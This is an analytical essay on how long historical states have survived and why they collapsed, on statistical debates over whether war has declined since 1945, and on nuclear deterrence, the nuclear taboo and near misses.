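An earlier study of 42 ancient empires found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the 324 states and on 291 societies from Seshat. It used survival analysis, a method from medical research that takes the states that reached a given age and estimates the hazard rate at that age from the share that ended soon afterward.

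The hazard rate rose steeply for about 200 years and then stayed roughly level. Both datasets showed this pattern, and it remained when the researchers left out dynasties, which often end in succession disputes. By contrast, Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) notes that a person's risk of death doubles about every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives past 100. A state that gets through its first two centuries still faces a high risk, but that risk stops growing, and a few states have lasted for millennia.

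It may still come from gaps in the record. If a state lasted only 15 years, archaeologists may never find it, or historians may call it a revolt. Seshat also samples most societies once a century, so a short-lived state can fall between two samples. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, built a model in which states do not age at all. The number of states that last t years is proportional to e^(−at), where a is a constant yearly risk. The chance that historians record such a state is 1 − e^(−bt), which is near zero for very short lives and approaches 1 for long ones. Recorded lifespans then follow the product

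e^(−at) × (1 − e^(−bt))

If the true average lifespan is 150 years and b is 1/150, historians would record 28 percent of the states that lasted 50 years and 86 percent of those that lasted 300. The most common recorded lifespan would be about 104 years and the average would be 225, which would look like aging even though the risk of collapse never changed. Wand's model fits the MOROS data almost exactly as well as the aging model does, and fits the Seshat data only slightly worse. Wand does not claim to have refuted Scheffer and colleagues. But both datasets probably miss short-lived states, so the evidence for aging is weaker than their matching results suggest. Missing those states would also make the published average lifespans too long.

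*Theories and Models*, a survey of work on collapse, describes the writer Nassim Taleb's idea that the risk falls with age for things that do not physically wear out, including civilizations, so the longer they have lasted, the longer they are likely to continue. The state data do not support this, since the hazard rate either rises with age and then levels off or stays constant.

These patterns are hard to apply to global civilization because nobody knows how old it is. If it began in 1945, it is still at an age when the risk to states was rising, but if it began with the ocean voyages around 1500, it passed the 200-year mark long ago. Scheffer was also cautious about applying the patterns to modern states, saying in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that technology and economic cooperation may now have a stabilizing effect.

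### Why states fell

Scholars disagree about what makes states fragile. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies become fragile through the way they solve problems. They respond to threats and shortages by adding officials, soldiers, canals and rules. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones take more resources and achieve less. Eventually a society has no reserves left for a bad harvest or an invasion it could once have absorbed, and many of its members may be better off breaking away.

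The geographer Jared Diamond put more weight on environmental damage in *Collapse* (2005), but also considered climate, hostile neighbors, trade and a society's own response. In Diamond's account of Rapa Nui, the best-known case, the islanders cut down their forest and then descended into civil war. Kemp rejects this story in the Aeon essay. Kemp argues that the islanders lived sustainably until the nineteenth century, when colonialism and disease devastated them, and that only 111 remained by 1877. If Kemp is right, outsiders destroyed a society that is a standard example of self-destruction.

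Kemp attributes collapse to inequality. Rulers gain power where they can seize stored food, monopolize weapons and stop people from leaving. As they take more, rivals compete for the top positions, corruption spreads, and the state becomes too weak to survive a drought or rebellion. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, gives the example of Çatalhöyük, a settlement in what is now Turkey. Its people lived in similar houses and ate similar food for about 1,000 years. Then a common measure of inequality doubled within three centuries, and a few centuries later they had abandoned the site.

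Wismayer reports that signs of growing inequality preceded decline in almost every case. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many premodern states were grossly unequal, including some long-lived ones. To test whether rising inequality leads to collapse, we would need to know how often it rose without one. Kemp and Scheffer, the two leading users of the MOROS data, also seem to disagree about whether the form of government matters. Kemp finds that more democratic societies tend to be more resilient, while Scheffer told Resource that a state's form of government made very little difference to its chances of survival. Few premodern states were democratic, so the data give little basis for a comparison. Kemp's 2024 dataset recorded when states ended but not why, so it cannot settle the larger dispute either.

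Other archaeologists question whether most of the societies in these accounts collapsed at all. *Questioning Collapse* (2010), which Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee edited partly in response to Diamond, argues that most adapted and changed. On this view, writers who treat the end of a palace or dynasty as the end of a people overlook everyone who moved, switched crops or lived under new rulers.

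### The Classic Maya under four definitions

Whether the Maya count as a case of collapse depends on the definition. Between about 750 and 1050, people abandoned some Maya cities, and Kemp's Aeon essay puts the rise in the death rate at 10 to 15 percent. If that is a relative increase, a society that normally lost 30 of every 1,000 people a year would have lost 33 to 35. Other Maya areas flourished in the same period, and writing, trade and city life continued until after the Spanish arrived in the 1500s.

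| What "collapse" means | Did the Classic Maya collapse? |
|---|---|
| The end of a state | Yes, repeatedly, as royal governments in different cities failed |
| Kemp's definition: power systems fragment, with losses of hierarchy, population density and energy use | Yes in the abandoned cities, no in the areas that flourished |
| A rapid, lasting loss of order, population or complexity across a region | Doubtful, because the decline took about three centuries |
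| The end of a people and its culture | No |

Researchers who agree on what happened to the Maya could therefore count dozens of collapses, one or none. MOROS lists none, because Kemp found the Maya too hard to classify.

### From a fallen state to a fallen world

Three features of past collapses make it hard to treat them as small versions of a global one.

Many states fell to outsiders. According to Peace Magazine, Kemp's book reports that 50 of 202 states in a count starting in 1816 have disappeared, 35 of them violently. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulated the premodern Old World and found that 30 percent of simulated states fell through internal crises, while neighbors annexed the rest. The largest simulated empires all fell from within, since few rivals were strong enough to conquer them. This result comes from the model's assumptions rather than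 a count of real empires, but it suggests that causes are hard to divide into internal and external. The archaeologist Tim Kohler, who worked with Scheffer, says that droughts and other outside shocks are often only triggers, and that whether they cause a collapse depends on the society's internal condition.

Whether a cause counts as internal or external also depends on scale. When one state conquers another, the cause is external to the loser but internal to humanity as a whole, so conquests are relevant to self-destruction. They are evidence that people attack one another, but after an annexation the conqueror still has a working government, and most of the annexed state's population usually survives.

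Collapses were also usually slow. The Bronze Age states of the eastern Mediterranean fell over decades, although historians often use the single date 1177 BCE. Kirkus Reviews cites Kemp's remark that a peasant in the Italian countryside might not have noticed the fall of Rome. Exceptions include Teotihuacan in Mexico, which ended in a great fire. Slow decline gives people time to move and adapt, but past collapses were slow partly because of the technology of the time. No ancient army could destroy cities on several continents in one day, so the speed of past collapses is a poor guide to how fast a nuclear war would unfold.

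The third feature is that people survived, and some did better afterward. NDIAS's *EHUM Talk* (2023), a summary of a lecture by Kemp, claims that collapses "have usually been a good thing for most people". Height, which reflects childhood diet and health, is one piece of evidence. Wismayer reports that by the end of the western Roman Empire, people were eight centimeters shorter than the earlier trend predicted, and that people in the Mediterranean began to grow taller again after Rome declined. Kemp also points to Somalia, where maternal deaths fell by 30 percent and extreme poverty by 20 percent in the decade after the dictatorship fell in 1991.

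Height is an uncertain measure of how well people lived. Crowded cities and long-distance trade spread disease, which can stunt children even in a society with plenty of goods. A falling population also leaves more land for each survivor. The Black Death killed as many as half of all Europeans, and inequality fell afterward. Better conditions after a collapse are evidence that recovery is possible, but they do not show that the collapse did little harm.

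The Pueblo societies of the American Southwest went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, according to the BBC article, and rebuilt after the first three. The crises were roughly two centuries apart on average, and in each, population, maize farming and town life declined while violence rose. Just before a collapse, the societies recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts. But *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* concludes that downturns made the surviving populations more resilient, perhaps because people learned more about their land and strengthened local ties. Both findings can be true, because a state can become more fragile while the people who outlive it become better at coping. Modern industrial society has had no comparable practice at recovering from a global collapse.

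### A world with no outside

Past recoveries often relied on places that had not collapsed. After the fall of Mycenaean Greece, the Greeks lost their script and wrote almost nothing for centuries. They regained writing by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people to the east. A global collapse might leave no such neighbor. Recovery would not require outside help, since people in several parts of the world invented writing independently, but it could be far slower without it.

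Kemp's Aeon essay gives four further reasons why a modern collapse could be worse. People now depend on systems such as electricity, whose failure in New York in 1977 led to widespread looting and more than 4,500 arrests. Few people know how to live off the land or make even simple industrial goods. Weapons are more dangerous, and tightly connected networks can spread failures. These reasons are plausible, but none comes from the lifespans of ancient states, and some have counterexamples. The Soviet Union had 39,000 nuclear weapons when it fell, and its collapse did not lead to nuclear war. That is only one case, and Kemp is also concerned about what happened afterward to the weapons and materials, some of which escaped control.

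Kemp nevertheless thinks "self-termination is most likely", as Tangermann quotes him in *Expert Says Collapse of Human Civilization Looks Like the Most Likely Scenario*. Peace Magazine reports an estimate in the book of a 20 to 50 percent chance of global societal collapse before 2100. That estimate includes collapses from which humanity might recover, so it is not an estimate of self-destruction. It also depends on a judgment about modern dangers that cannot come from counting fallen states.

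The Peace Magazine review points out that Kemp calls the modern world "simply an intensification of the past" but contradicts this elsewhere. If the modern world closely resembles the past, collapse may be common, but people should survive it and rebuild. A world different enough for collapse to be permanent may also collapse at a different rate. A forecaster who assumes that collapse is as frequent as it was in the past but more severe therefore needs a separate argument that weapons and global networks have made recovery harder without also making collapse less frequent.

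### A simulation of collapse and recovery

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, from April 2026, simulates collapse and recovery, and its results depend on its assumptions. Each simulated civilization starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount each year. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, lies dormant for a set period, and then restarts with a fraction of its original stock. The researchers ran ten imagined futures 200 times each, over 1,000 years. In seven of them, civilization collapsed in every run. In another, it avoided collapse in about two-thirds of runs, and in the remaining two it never collapsed.

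Simple arithmetic reproduces one of the worst results. In a future called "Living with the Land", civilization starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. After a century of dormancy, it restarts with 60 units, which last 24 years, and the cycle repeats. Over 1,000 years, it collapses seven times and is active for 384 years, or 38 percent of the time, almost exactly the simulation's average. The two futures that never collapsed could not have done so, because they had no resource depletion and no risk of disaster.

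The researchers state that their values for losses and recovery are "not based on empirical observation". The model's rules also restart civilization after every collapse, so it cannot be used to estimate the chance of permanent collapse. It is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. In most of the futures that collapsed, the results depended more on how fast people used up resources, and on how much of the stock they had after a collapse, than on the yearly risk of disaster. There are historical examples of regional recovery, but no measurements of how much would remain after a global collapse.

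## Whether war has declined since 1945

Conquerors ended many of the states in Kemp's count, and a war between great powers is one of the most obvious ways humanity could cause a global catastrophe. The 80 years without nuclear war are too short a record to show whether that danger is growing or shrinking, but researchers have recorded the dates and sizes of hundreds of wars since 1800. If large wars have become less likely, a prior drawn from earlier centuries is too high, but the earlier rate may still apply if the calm since 1945 could easily be luck.

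### Pinker's thesis

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that almost every kind of violence has declined over the long run. The book covers homicide, deaths in battle and war between great powers. A decline in one of these is weak evidence of a decline in the others.

The homicide rate, which has the longest record, fell at least tenfold in western Europe between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century. But European homicide rates were already low by medieval standards when the two world wars began, so a population can become much less murderous without losing its capacity for war.

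Battle deaths per person measure the chance that a randomly chosen person will die in combat. Bethany Lacina, Nils Petter Gleditsch and Bruce Russett found in 2006 that this risk had fallen worldwide since the Second World War. Pinker drew on such figures.

Great-power war matters most for self-destruction, because great powers have the most destructive weapons. The historian John Lewis Gaddis coined the term "long peace" in 1986 for the surprising absence of all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The term now refers to the absence of direct, very large wars between great powers since 1945. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel stress in *After the Hemoclysm* that Gaddis never meant that the world was peaceful. He described the same four decades as full of "protracted and devastating limited wars".

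Pinker thought that a war killing 100 million people was extremely unlikely but, in an age of nuclear weapons, "not astronomically unlikely".

### Richardson's two rules

Pinker's critics build on the work of Lewis Fry Richardson, an English Quaker and meteorologist who drove an ambulance in the First World War. Richardson studied wars between 1820 and 1945 and proposed two rules, which Clauset (2019) restates in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*. The first is that wars break out at random at a constant average rate, a pattern called a Poisson process, so a long gap makes the next war neither more nor less likely. The second is that war sizes follow a power law, in which the chance that a war kills x people is proportional to

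x^(−α)

where α is a constant greater than 1. The share of wars that kill at least x people is then proportional to x^(−(α − 1)). If α is 1.5, wars at least 100 times as deadly are only ten times as rare.

Human heights do not follow a power law, but Clauset imagines a United States in which they do, with the real average of 1.7 meters. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimeters tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking past them in random order would see long runs of tiny people and, rarely, a giant.

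The sizes of wars have a similar heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, very large wars account for much of the total deaths. In the data that Spagat and van Weezel (2018) use in *On the Decline of War*, the First World War killed 499 people in battle for every 100,000 then alive, and the Second World War killed 781. The next deadliest war by this measure, the American Civil War, killed 52.

When war sizes have a tail like this, a long period without a very large war is only weak evidence of safety. Of the 362 wars that began between 1816 and 1945, two, or about 0.6 percent, were at least as large as the First World War. If each new war independently has the same chance of growing that large, there is about a 30 percent chance that none of the next 200 will.

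### Clauset's test of the long peace

Clauset, a computer scientist, tested whether Richardson's rules still hold when the record includes the postwar decades. He used the Correlates of War project, a standard list of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, which recorded 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and a power law with exponent α = 1.53 fit the sizes of the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Both the timing and the sizes were consistent with a process that did not change over the period.

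Clauset then looked at large wars, meaning the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars that began | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 alone | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Large wars were about half as frequent after 1939 as before. To test whether chance could explain this, Clauset kept the years in which the 95 wars began and gave each war a size drawn at random from the recorded sizes. Of these simulated histories, 62 percent contained a period at least as long and as free of large wars as 1940–2003, and about 11 percent contained one as violent as 1914–1939.

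The 62 percent figure is the chance of a stretch this quiet anywhere in the 181 years. If there was a reason to single out the decades after 1945 in advance, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, the relevant figure is the chance that those particular decades would be so quiet. At the average rate, about 34 wars begin in 64 years. If each has a one in four chance of being large, the chance that five or fewer are large is roughly 11 percent. That makes luck a less plausible explanation but does not rule it out.

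If the process that produces wars has not changed, another war on the scale of the Second World War is fairly likely. Clauset puts the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths, about 16.6 million, at 43 percent per century. A rough calculation gives 37 percent. About 54 percent of the 95 wars reached 7,061 deaths, and with a power-law exponent of 1.53, about 1.6 percent of those would reach 16.6 million. That is 0.9 percent of all wars, which at 52 wars a century gives a 37 percent chance of at least one. Clauset's estimate comes from fitting the model to many resampled versions of the data, some with heavier tails.

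Such a war would still fall far short of self-destruction. Today, 16.6 million battle deaths would be about 0.2 percent of humanity, and even if several times as many civilians died, the total would be well below the 10 percent that defines a global catastrophe.

Clauset also asked how long the calm would have to last before it became convincing evidence of change. If large wars keep starting every 12.8 years, the pattern will not become statistically significant until about 100 years after 2003. Without any large wars at all, that date would come only a few decades sooner. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller had earlier suggested waiting 150 years after the last major war, according to Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*

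But failing to detect a change does not show that nothing changed. Clauset acknowledges that 95 wars are a small sample and concludes only that any change cannot have been dramatic. Spagat and van Weezel point out that the data fit other hypotheses equally well. For example, wars with more than five million battle deaths might have become almost impossible after 1945, and the data would look the same because no later war has come close to that size.

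Clauset finds the stability mysterious, given how much population, trade, weapons and the number of states changed over the period. It may be partly a coincidence. Europe became more peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and the two trends may have canceled out. If so, a real change among the great powers would not show up in the global figures.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb reached a stronger conclusion in 2016. They studied 565 wars, starting with Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in the first century. Using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest events in a series, they found no evidence of change. In a companion paper, they wrote that "there is no scientific basis for narratives about change in risk".

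Spagat and van Weezel object that Cirillo and Taleb have refused to let other researchers examine their data, and that the analysis covers the whole period at once instead of comparing the wars before and after a date such as 1945. For example, if a coin's chance of heads dropped from 50 to 30 percent after the first 500 of 565 tosses, the full series would still look much like tosses of a fair coin.

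### Evidence of a change around 1950

Spagat and van Weezel changed Clauset's test in four ways. They used a list by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch that includes more wars outside Europe, added civil wars, divided battle deaths by world population, and tried 1950 as well as 1945 as the turning point. In their data, three of the 362 wars through 1945 caused at least 52 battle deaths per 100,000 people worldwide. If nothing changed after 1945, each later war had a 3 in 362 chance of being that deadly, and the chance that none of the 212 wars from 1946 to 2007 reached that level was (359/362)^212, or 17 percent. They repeated this calculation for every size of war.

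With 1945 as the turning point, no p-value fell below 5 percent, the usual threshold for rejecting chance. With 1950, many did, and some fell below 1 percent. The data are the same, but the later date puts the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War in the earlier period, along with the six other deadliest wars per head. A researcher who picks a turning point after seeing when the big wars happened can make a decline look more certain than it is.

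Some reasons to pick 1950 are independent, though. Spagat and colleagues cite historians and political scientists who see the Korean War as a turning point in the Cold War. Before it, American planners had hardly considered fighting a limited war. In Korea, each side tried to take the other's half of the peninsula, suffered terrible losses, failed and settled for containment. The superpowers kept competing around the world, but with more restraint. This makes the date less arbitrary, although these scholars also knew that no world war had followed.

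In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) estimated from the data when the distribution of war sizes changed. Their method lists the wars in chronological order and divides the list into segments within which the wars have a similar spread of sizes. More divisions always improve the fit, so the method subtracts a penalty for each one. Fagan and colleagues first tested many versions of the method on artificial data with a known change, and most reported the wrong number of changes. They kept two versions and put most trust in the dates that both identified.

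One analysis of the Correlates of War data found changes in total battle deaths just before the First World War and just after the Second. Across all the datasets it used, other likely dates were the 1830s and 1994. The two main changes are consistent with a long peace, but also with a less hopeful account in which 1910–1950 was exceptionally violent and the world then returned to something more normal. On that account, a forecaster needs to know what caused the violent decades and whether those causes could recur.

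Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård also looked for a date when the pattern of war changed, using the same interstate wars as Clauset. They found possible turning points in 1950 and 1965, as van Weezel (2020) notes in *Decline of war or end of positive check?* A statistical search can therefore find a likely change even when the data do not rule out that nothing changed. But the 15-year gap between the two dates suggests that the evidence for any particular date is weak.

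Better data strengthen the case for decline. The Correlates of War project counts nineteenth-century wars between states only if Britain and France recognized both sides. Its list therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and China appears to be at peace until 1884, long after the Opium Wars. These gaps make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was and could hide a later decline. Spagat and colleagues instead used Project Mars, which lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 with at least 500 battlefield deaths each, whether or not the fighters belonged to recognized states.

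In this list, an average of about 1.34 wars began each year from 1800 to 1950. At that rate, about 82 would have begun from 1951 to 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, a count that low would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. For wars that killed more than the median of 4,178 people, the earlier rate would have produced about 40, but 28 began. A count that low would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time.

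The evidence of a decline is much weaker for the largest wars. Only 14 wars in the list killed more than 100,000 soldiers, three of them before 1900, seven between 1900 and 1950, and four afterward. Wars of that size were about twice as frequent after 1950 as in the nineteenth century, but far less frequent than in the decades between. Spagat and colleagues warn against reading too much into weak results for large wars, because their test would have had less than an even chance of detecting a 30 percent drop in the frequency of wars above the median size. But the decline they can demonstrate is mostly in smaller wars, and self-destruction would take a war larger than any on the list.

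### Total deaths or deaths per head

Much of this dispute depends on whether researchers divide deaths by world population. Van Weezel tested total deaths and deaths per head on the same 570 wars. With total deaths, the average probability of a decline was no higher than 37 percent for any turning point. With deaths per head, it was above 66 percent for every turning point from 1940 on and highest for 1947. In the Project Mars data, slightly under 1.5 times as many soldiers died in battle per year after 1950 as in the nineteenth century, but the rate per head was less than half as high.

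| Study | Wars | Total deaths | Deaths per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | 95 between states, 1823–2003 | No detectable change | Not tested |
| Spagat and van Weezel | 574 of all kinds, 1816–2007 | No comparable evidence of decline | Decline after 1950 for many sizes of war |
| Van Weezel | 570 of all kinds, 1816–2007 | Decline less likely than not | Decline likely, most of all from 1947 |
| Fagan and colleagues | Two large datasets | Changes near 1910 and 1950 | Similar changes, plus 1994 |
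| Spagat and colleagues | 252 conventional, 1800–2011 | Fewer wars after 1950, unclear for the largest | Stronger evidence, including for larger wars |

Some researchers divide war deaths by population to measure the risk to an average person. Spagat and colleagues make a comparison with homicide. In 2018, India had more than 12 times as many homicides as El Salvador, but its homicide rate was less than a sixteenth of El Salvador's. The count and the rate are useful for different purposes.

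Clauset objects that dividing war deaths by world population assumes that every person adds equally to the violence, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Population has grown so fast that this adjustment nearly always produces a decline. A war that killed a million people would have killed about 60 in every 100,000 in 1900 and about 12 today, even if governments behaved the same way.

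Extinction means the death of everyone, so deaths per head are a better guide than total deaths to how close a war came to ending humanity. They are a poor guide to whether governments have become more restrained. Spagat and van Weezel accept that wars may have become less dangerous to the average person while the process that determines their total death tolls stayed the same.

Both measures usually leave out civilians and deaths from disease. The Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China may have killed tens of millions of people, but Project Mars records only about 100,000 deaths in battle. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has argued that falling battle deaths also exaggerate the decline of war, because better medicine means that many soldiers who would once have died now survive with injuries. Spagat and colleagues reply that saving those lives is part of the decline. But survival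 rates might fall in a great-power war. An article from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs points out that survival often depends on flying the wounded quickly to a hospital, which is much harder when neither side controls the air.

### The debate and the data since Ukraine

Most of these datasets end before 2012, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 revived the argument. Fazal (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Is War in Decline?* and concluded that great-power wars have declined since 1945 but war in general has not necessarily declined. Fazal thinks the international norms and laws that many writers credit with reducing war have done more to change how governments talk about and present their wars than whether they fight them. For example, a government may go to war without formally declaring it. Fazal adds that talking about war as something bad may help to make it so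 in the longer term.

The Israeli scholar Azar Gat argues that war began to decline well before 1945, with both its frequency and its death rate falling sharply from 1815 onward, especially in the developed world. In *After Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Is the Decline of War a Delusion?* (2024), Gat divides today's world into a "zone of peace", which contains all the developed countries, and a "zone of war". Gat argues that the invasion of Ukraine does not refute the theory because both civil wars and wars between states have disappeared within the zone of peace.

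This division is useful for forecasting only if we can say which countries belong to the zone of peace before we see whether they fight. It also offers limited reassurance about self-destruction if a country with as many nuclear weapons as Russia is outside the zone. Specialists still disagree. Another article by Gat, in November 2024, led to a 62-page exchange among 16 researchers, *Is the decline of war a delusion?* (Gartzke, Spagat and colleagues, 2025).

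*UCDP* (2026), a summary from Uppsala University's conflict data program, reports 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state, the most since the data begin in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. They included fighting between Russia and Ukraine, between Iran and Israel, and between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons.

Uppsala counts conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year. Only 13 of the 65 conflicts reached 1,000 deaths, the program's threshold for a war, but that was the most wars since 1992. The war in Ukraine alone killed at least 94,700 people that year, about 62 percent of all battle-related deaths. Clauset would class it as a large war, but there has been one such war every 12.8 years on average since 1945, so it does not by itself end the long peace.

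Published totals for the year's deaths differ. Uppsala gives about 244,600, while a web page for *Conflict trends*, a report by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), gives more than 255,000. Both use Uppsala's data. The report's executive summary (Rustad 2026) puts the total at about 245,000 and lists roughly 153,000 deaths in conflicts involving states, 14,500 in conflicts between other groups and 76,500 in attacks on civilians, which add up to 244,000. The 255,000 figure is therefore probably a misprint for 245,000.

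Later revisions can change the death toll by more. Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg, who work on Uppsala's annual survey, first estimated almost 160,000 deaths in 2024, but PRIO now gives 188,000. The 2025 total may also rise from its current level of about 3 deaths per 100,000 people. The Second World War killed about 130 per 100,000 a year in battle alone.

Wars in the next few years could also strengthen or weaken the case for decline. Spagat and colleagues calculated that an unchanged rate of wars in the deadliest quarter of their list would remain plausible if four began in the 20 years after 2011. Five had begun in the previous 20 years. They thought the war in Ukraine almost surely belonged in that quarter.

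### From past wars to extinction

Some writers extrapolate from the sizes of past wars to estimate the chance of one that kills everyone. With Clauset's exponent of 1.53, about 1 war in 3,000 would kill eight billion people. Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead* (2019) implies almost the same chance, 3 in 10,000. At 52 wars a century, such odds give a 1.7 percent chance of extinction per century. The researcher Stephen Clare used a similar method and estimated 0.95 percent for 2023 to 2099.

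Small changes in the exponent have large effects. Clauset gives a margin of error of 0.07, and the table shows the result at each end of that range with the rest of the calculation unchanged.

| Exponent α | War as deadly as the Second World War, per century | War that kills eight billion, per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1.46 | 55% | 4.5% |
| 1.53 | 37% | 1.7% |
| 1.60 | 23% | 0.7% |

The curve also predicts impossible wars. With an exponent of 1.53, 69 percent of the wars that kill at least eight billion people would kill at least 16 billion, about twice as many people as exist. The real curve must bend downward at some death toll, but the data don't show whether that point is just above the toll of the Second World War or just below extinction. Other curves fit the observed wars about as well. In 2009, Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman found that a lognormal curve, which has a thinner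 tail, was also a plausible fit.

Vasco Grilo reaches a very different answer in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024). Grilo took estimates of the share of humanity, including civilians, that died in conflicts each year from 1400 to 2000, and fitted 111 types of curve to the worst tenth of those years. The median estimate of annual extinction risk was zero, but the 95th percentile was about 5 percent. Grilo rightly rejects the higher figure, because at that risk humanity would have had only about a 4 in 100 trillion chance of surviving those six centuries.

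Grilo then fitted power-law curves to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years. Using nearly half the years gave an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 8,000, close to Clare's estimate. Using only the 32 worst years gave about 1 in 110 billion. Grilo prefers the estimates from the worst years, because those years are the most relevant to extinction, and concludes that the risk is astronomically low.

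That conclusion depends on shaky data. Older records miss many deaths, so Grilo scaled up the recorded tolls using estimates by Peter Brecke, who compiled the data and called the estimates little better than wild guesses. The correction multiplies recorded deaths in the Thirty Years' War of 1618–1648 by more than 11, which makes its worst years deadlier per head than those of either world war. Many of the 32 worst years may therefore belong to one war in central Europe, which would make them much weaker evidence than 32 separate wars.

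Even perfect data on past wars could not settle what new weapons would do. Grilo replies that weapons also improved greatly between 1400 and 2000 without making extinction look likely. But for most of that period, a war could grow only as fast as governments could raise, feed and move armies. In 2004, Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued that the largest wars are rarer than a power law predicts, partly because public opposition grows and huge wars become too complex to manage. Neither limit would do much to slow an exchange of nuclear missiles, which could be over within hours, or a germ that spreads by itself.

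New weapons could also make leaders more cautious and large wars less frequent, so the old curve could be wrong in either direction. The only war with nuclear attacks was between a country with two bombs and an enemy with none. The death toll of a war between two nuclear powers would depend on how many warheads they used, what they targeted and what a few leaders decided, and records of past battle deaths don't contain that information.

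## Nuclear weapons since 1945: restraint, luck and near misses

Since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, no leader has ordered a nuclear attack, although many people in the early Cold War expected one. They also expected the weapons to spread much faster than they did. In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that a US president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. By 1975, six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel had probably built one in secret. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons: Britain, China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

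Kennedy was pressing for a ban on nuclear tests, so his forecast was partly a warning about what would happen if governments did nothing. Governments signed a partial test ban in August 1963 and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for signature in 1968. Having nine nuclear-armed states rather than 25 matters because any two of them could in principle fight a nuclear war. Nine states make 36 possible pairs and 25 would make 300, although most pairs have no dispute serious enough to cause a war.

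Some countries also gave up nuclear weapons or stopped trying to build them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia by 1996, though Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. Sweden, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya ended weapons programs, the last three under heavy foreign pressure. Much of this restraint therefore depended on powerful countries being willing to enforce it.

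The number of nuclear warheads worldwide peaked at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook (SIPRI 2026) estimates that 12,187 remained at the start of 2026, including 2,100 to 2,200 on missiles kept on high alert. This reduction of more than 80 percent has limited how destructive a nuclear war could be, but it may have done little to make one less likely, since a leader could start a nuclear war with a single warhead.

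### Deterrence, taboo and luck

Deterrence theory holds that a government will not launch a nuclear attack if it expects one in return, so each side needs weapons that would survive a first strike. In *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*, a 2019 analysis for Rethink Priorities, Luisa Rodriguez judges that both countries have such weapons. The theory fits the behavior of the two superpowers, which armed each other's enemies for four decades but avoided all-out war with each other. It explains restraint less well in wars against countries that could not retaliate. The United States lost in Vietnam without using a nuclear weapon, and the Soviet Union did the same in Afghanistan. Deterrence might still explain American restraint, since North Vietnam had nuclear-armed backers. But Argentina had none when it fought Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982, and Britain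 did not use nuclear weapons either.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald explains such cases by a nuclear taboo, a shared sense that using these weapons is wrong whatever the military advantage. *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) traces how American officials discussed nuclear weapons in private. In 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo. Their agreement is better evidence that the taboo existed than public speeches against nuclear weapons are, because they found it inconvenient.

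Ordinary Americans seem less attached to the nuclear taboo. In a 2013 study, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked them how the United States should destroy a terrorist laboratory. When nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to work, about a fifth preferred the nuclear one, but when it was twice as likely to work, about half did. In 2017, Sagan and Valentino described a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would spare 20,000 American soldiers. About 60 percent of respondents approved of the strike, even in a version where it killed two million civilians. People might react differently to a real strike than they do in a survey, and Tannenwald's argument mainly concerns leaders. But the results suggest that voters might not object if a president wanted to use nuclear weapons.

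Benoît Pelopidas, who studies nuclear history, argues that scholars of both schools leave too little room for luck. Pelopidas uses the word for cases in which the outcome did not depend on anyone's control over the weapons, or in which people avoided disaster because control failed. In 1961, for example, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. Rethink Priorities reports that one completed three of its four arming steps. The last switch prevented an explosion, which neither fear of retaliation nor moral disgust could have done once the bomb was falling.

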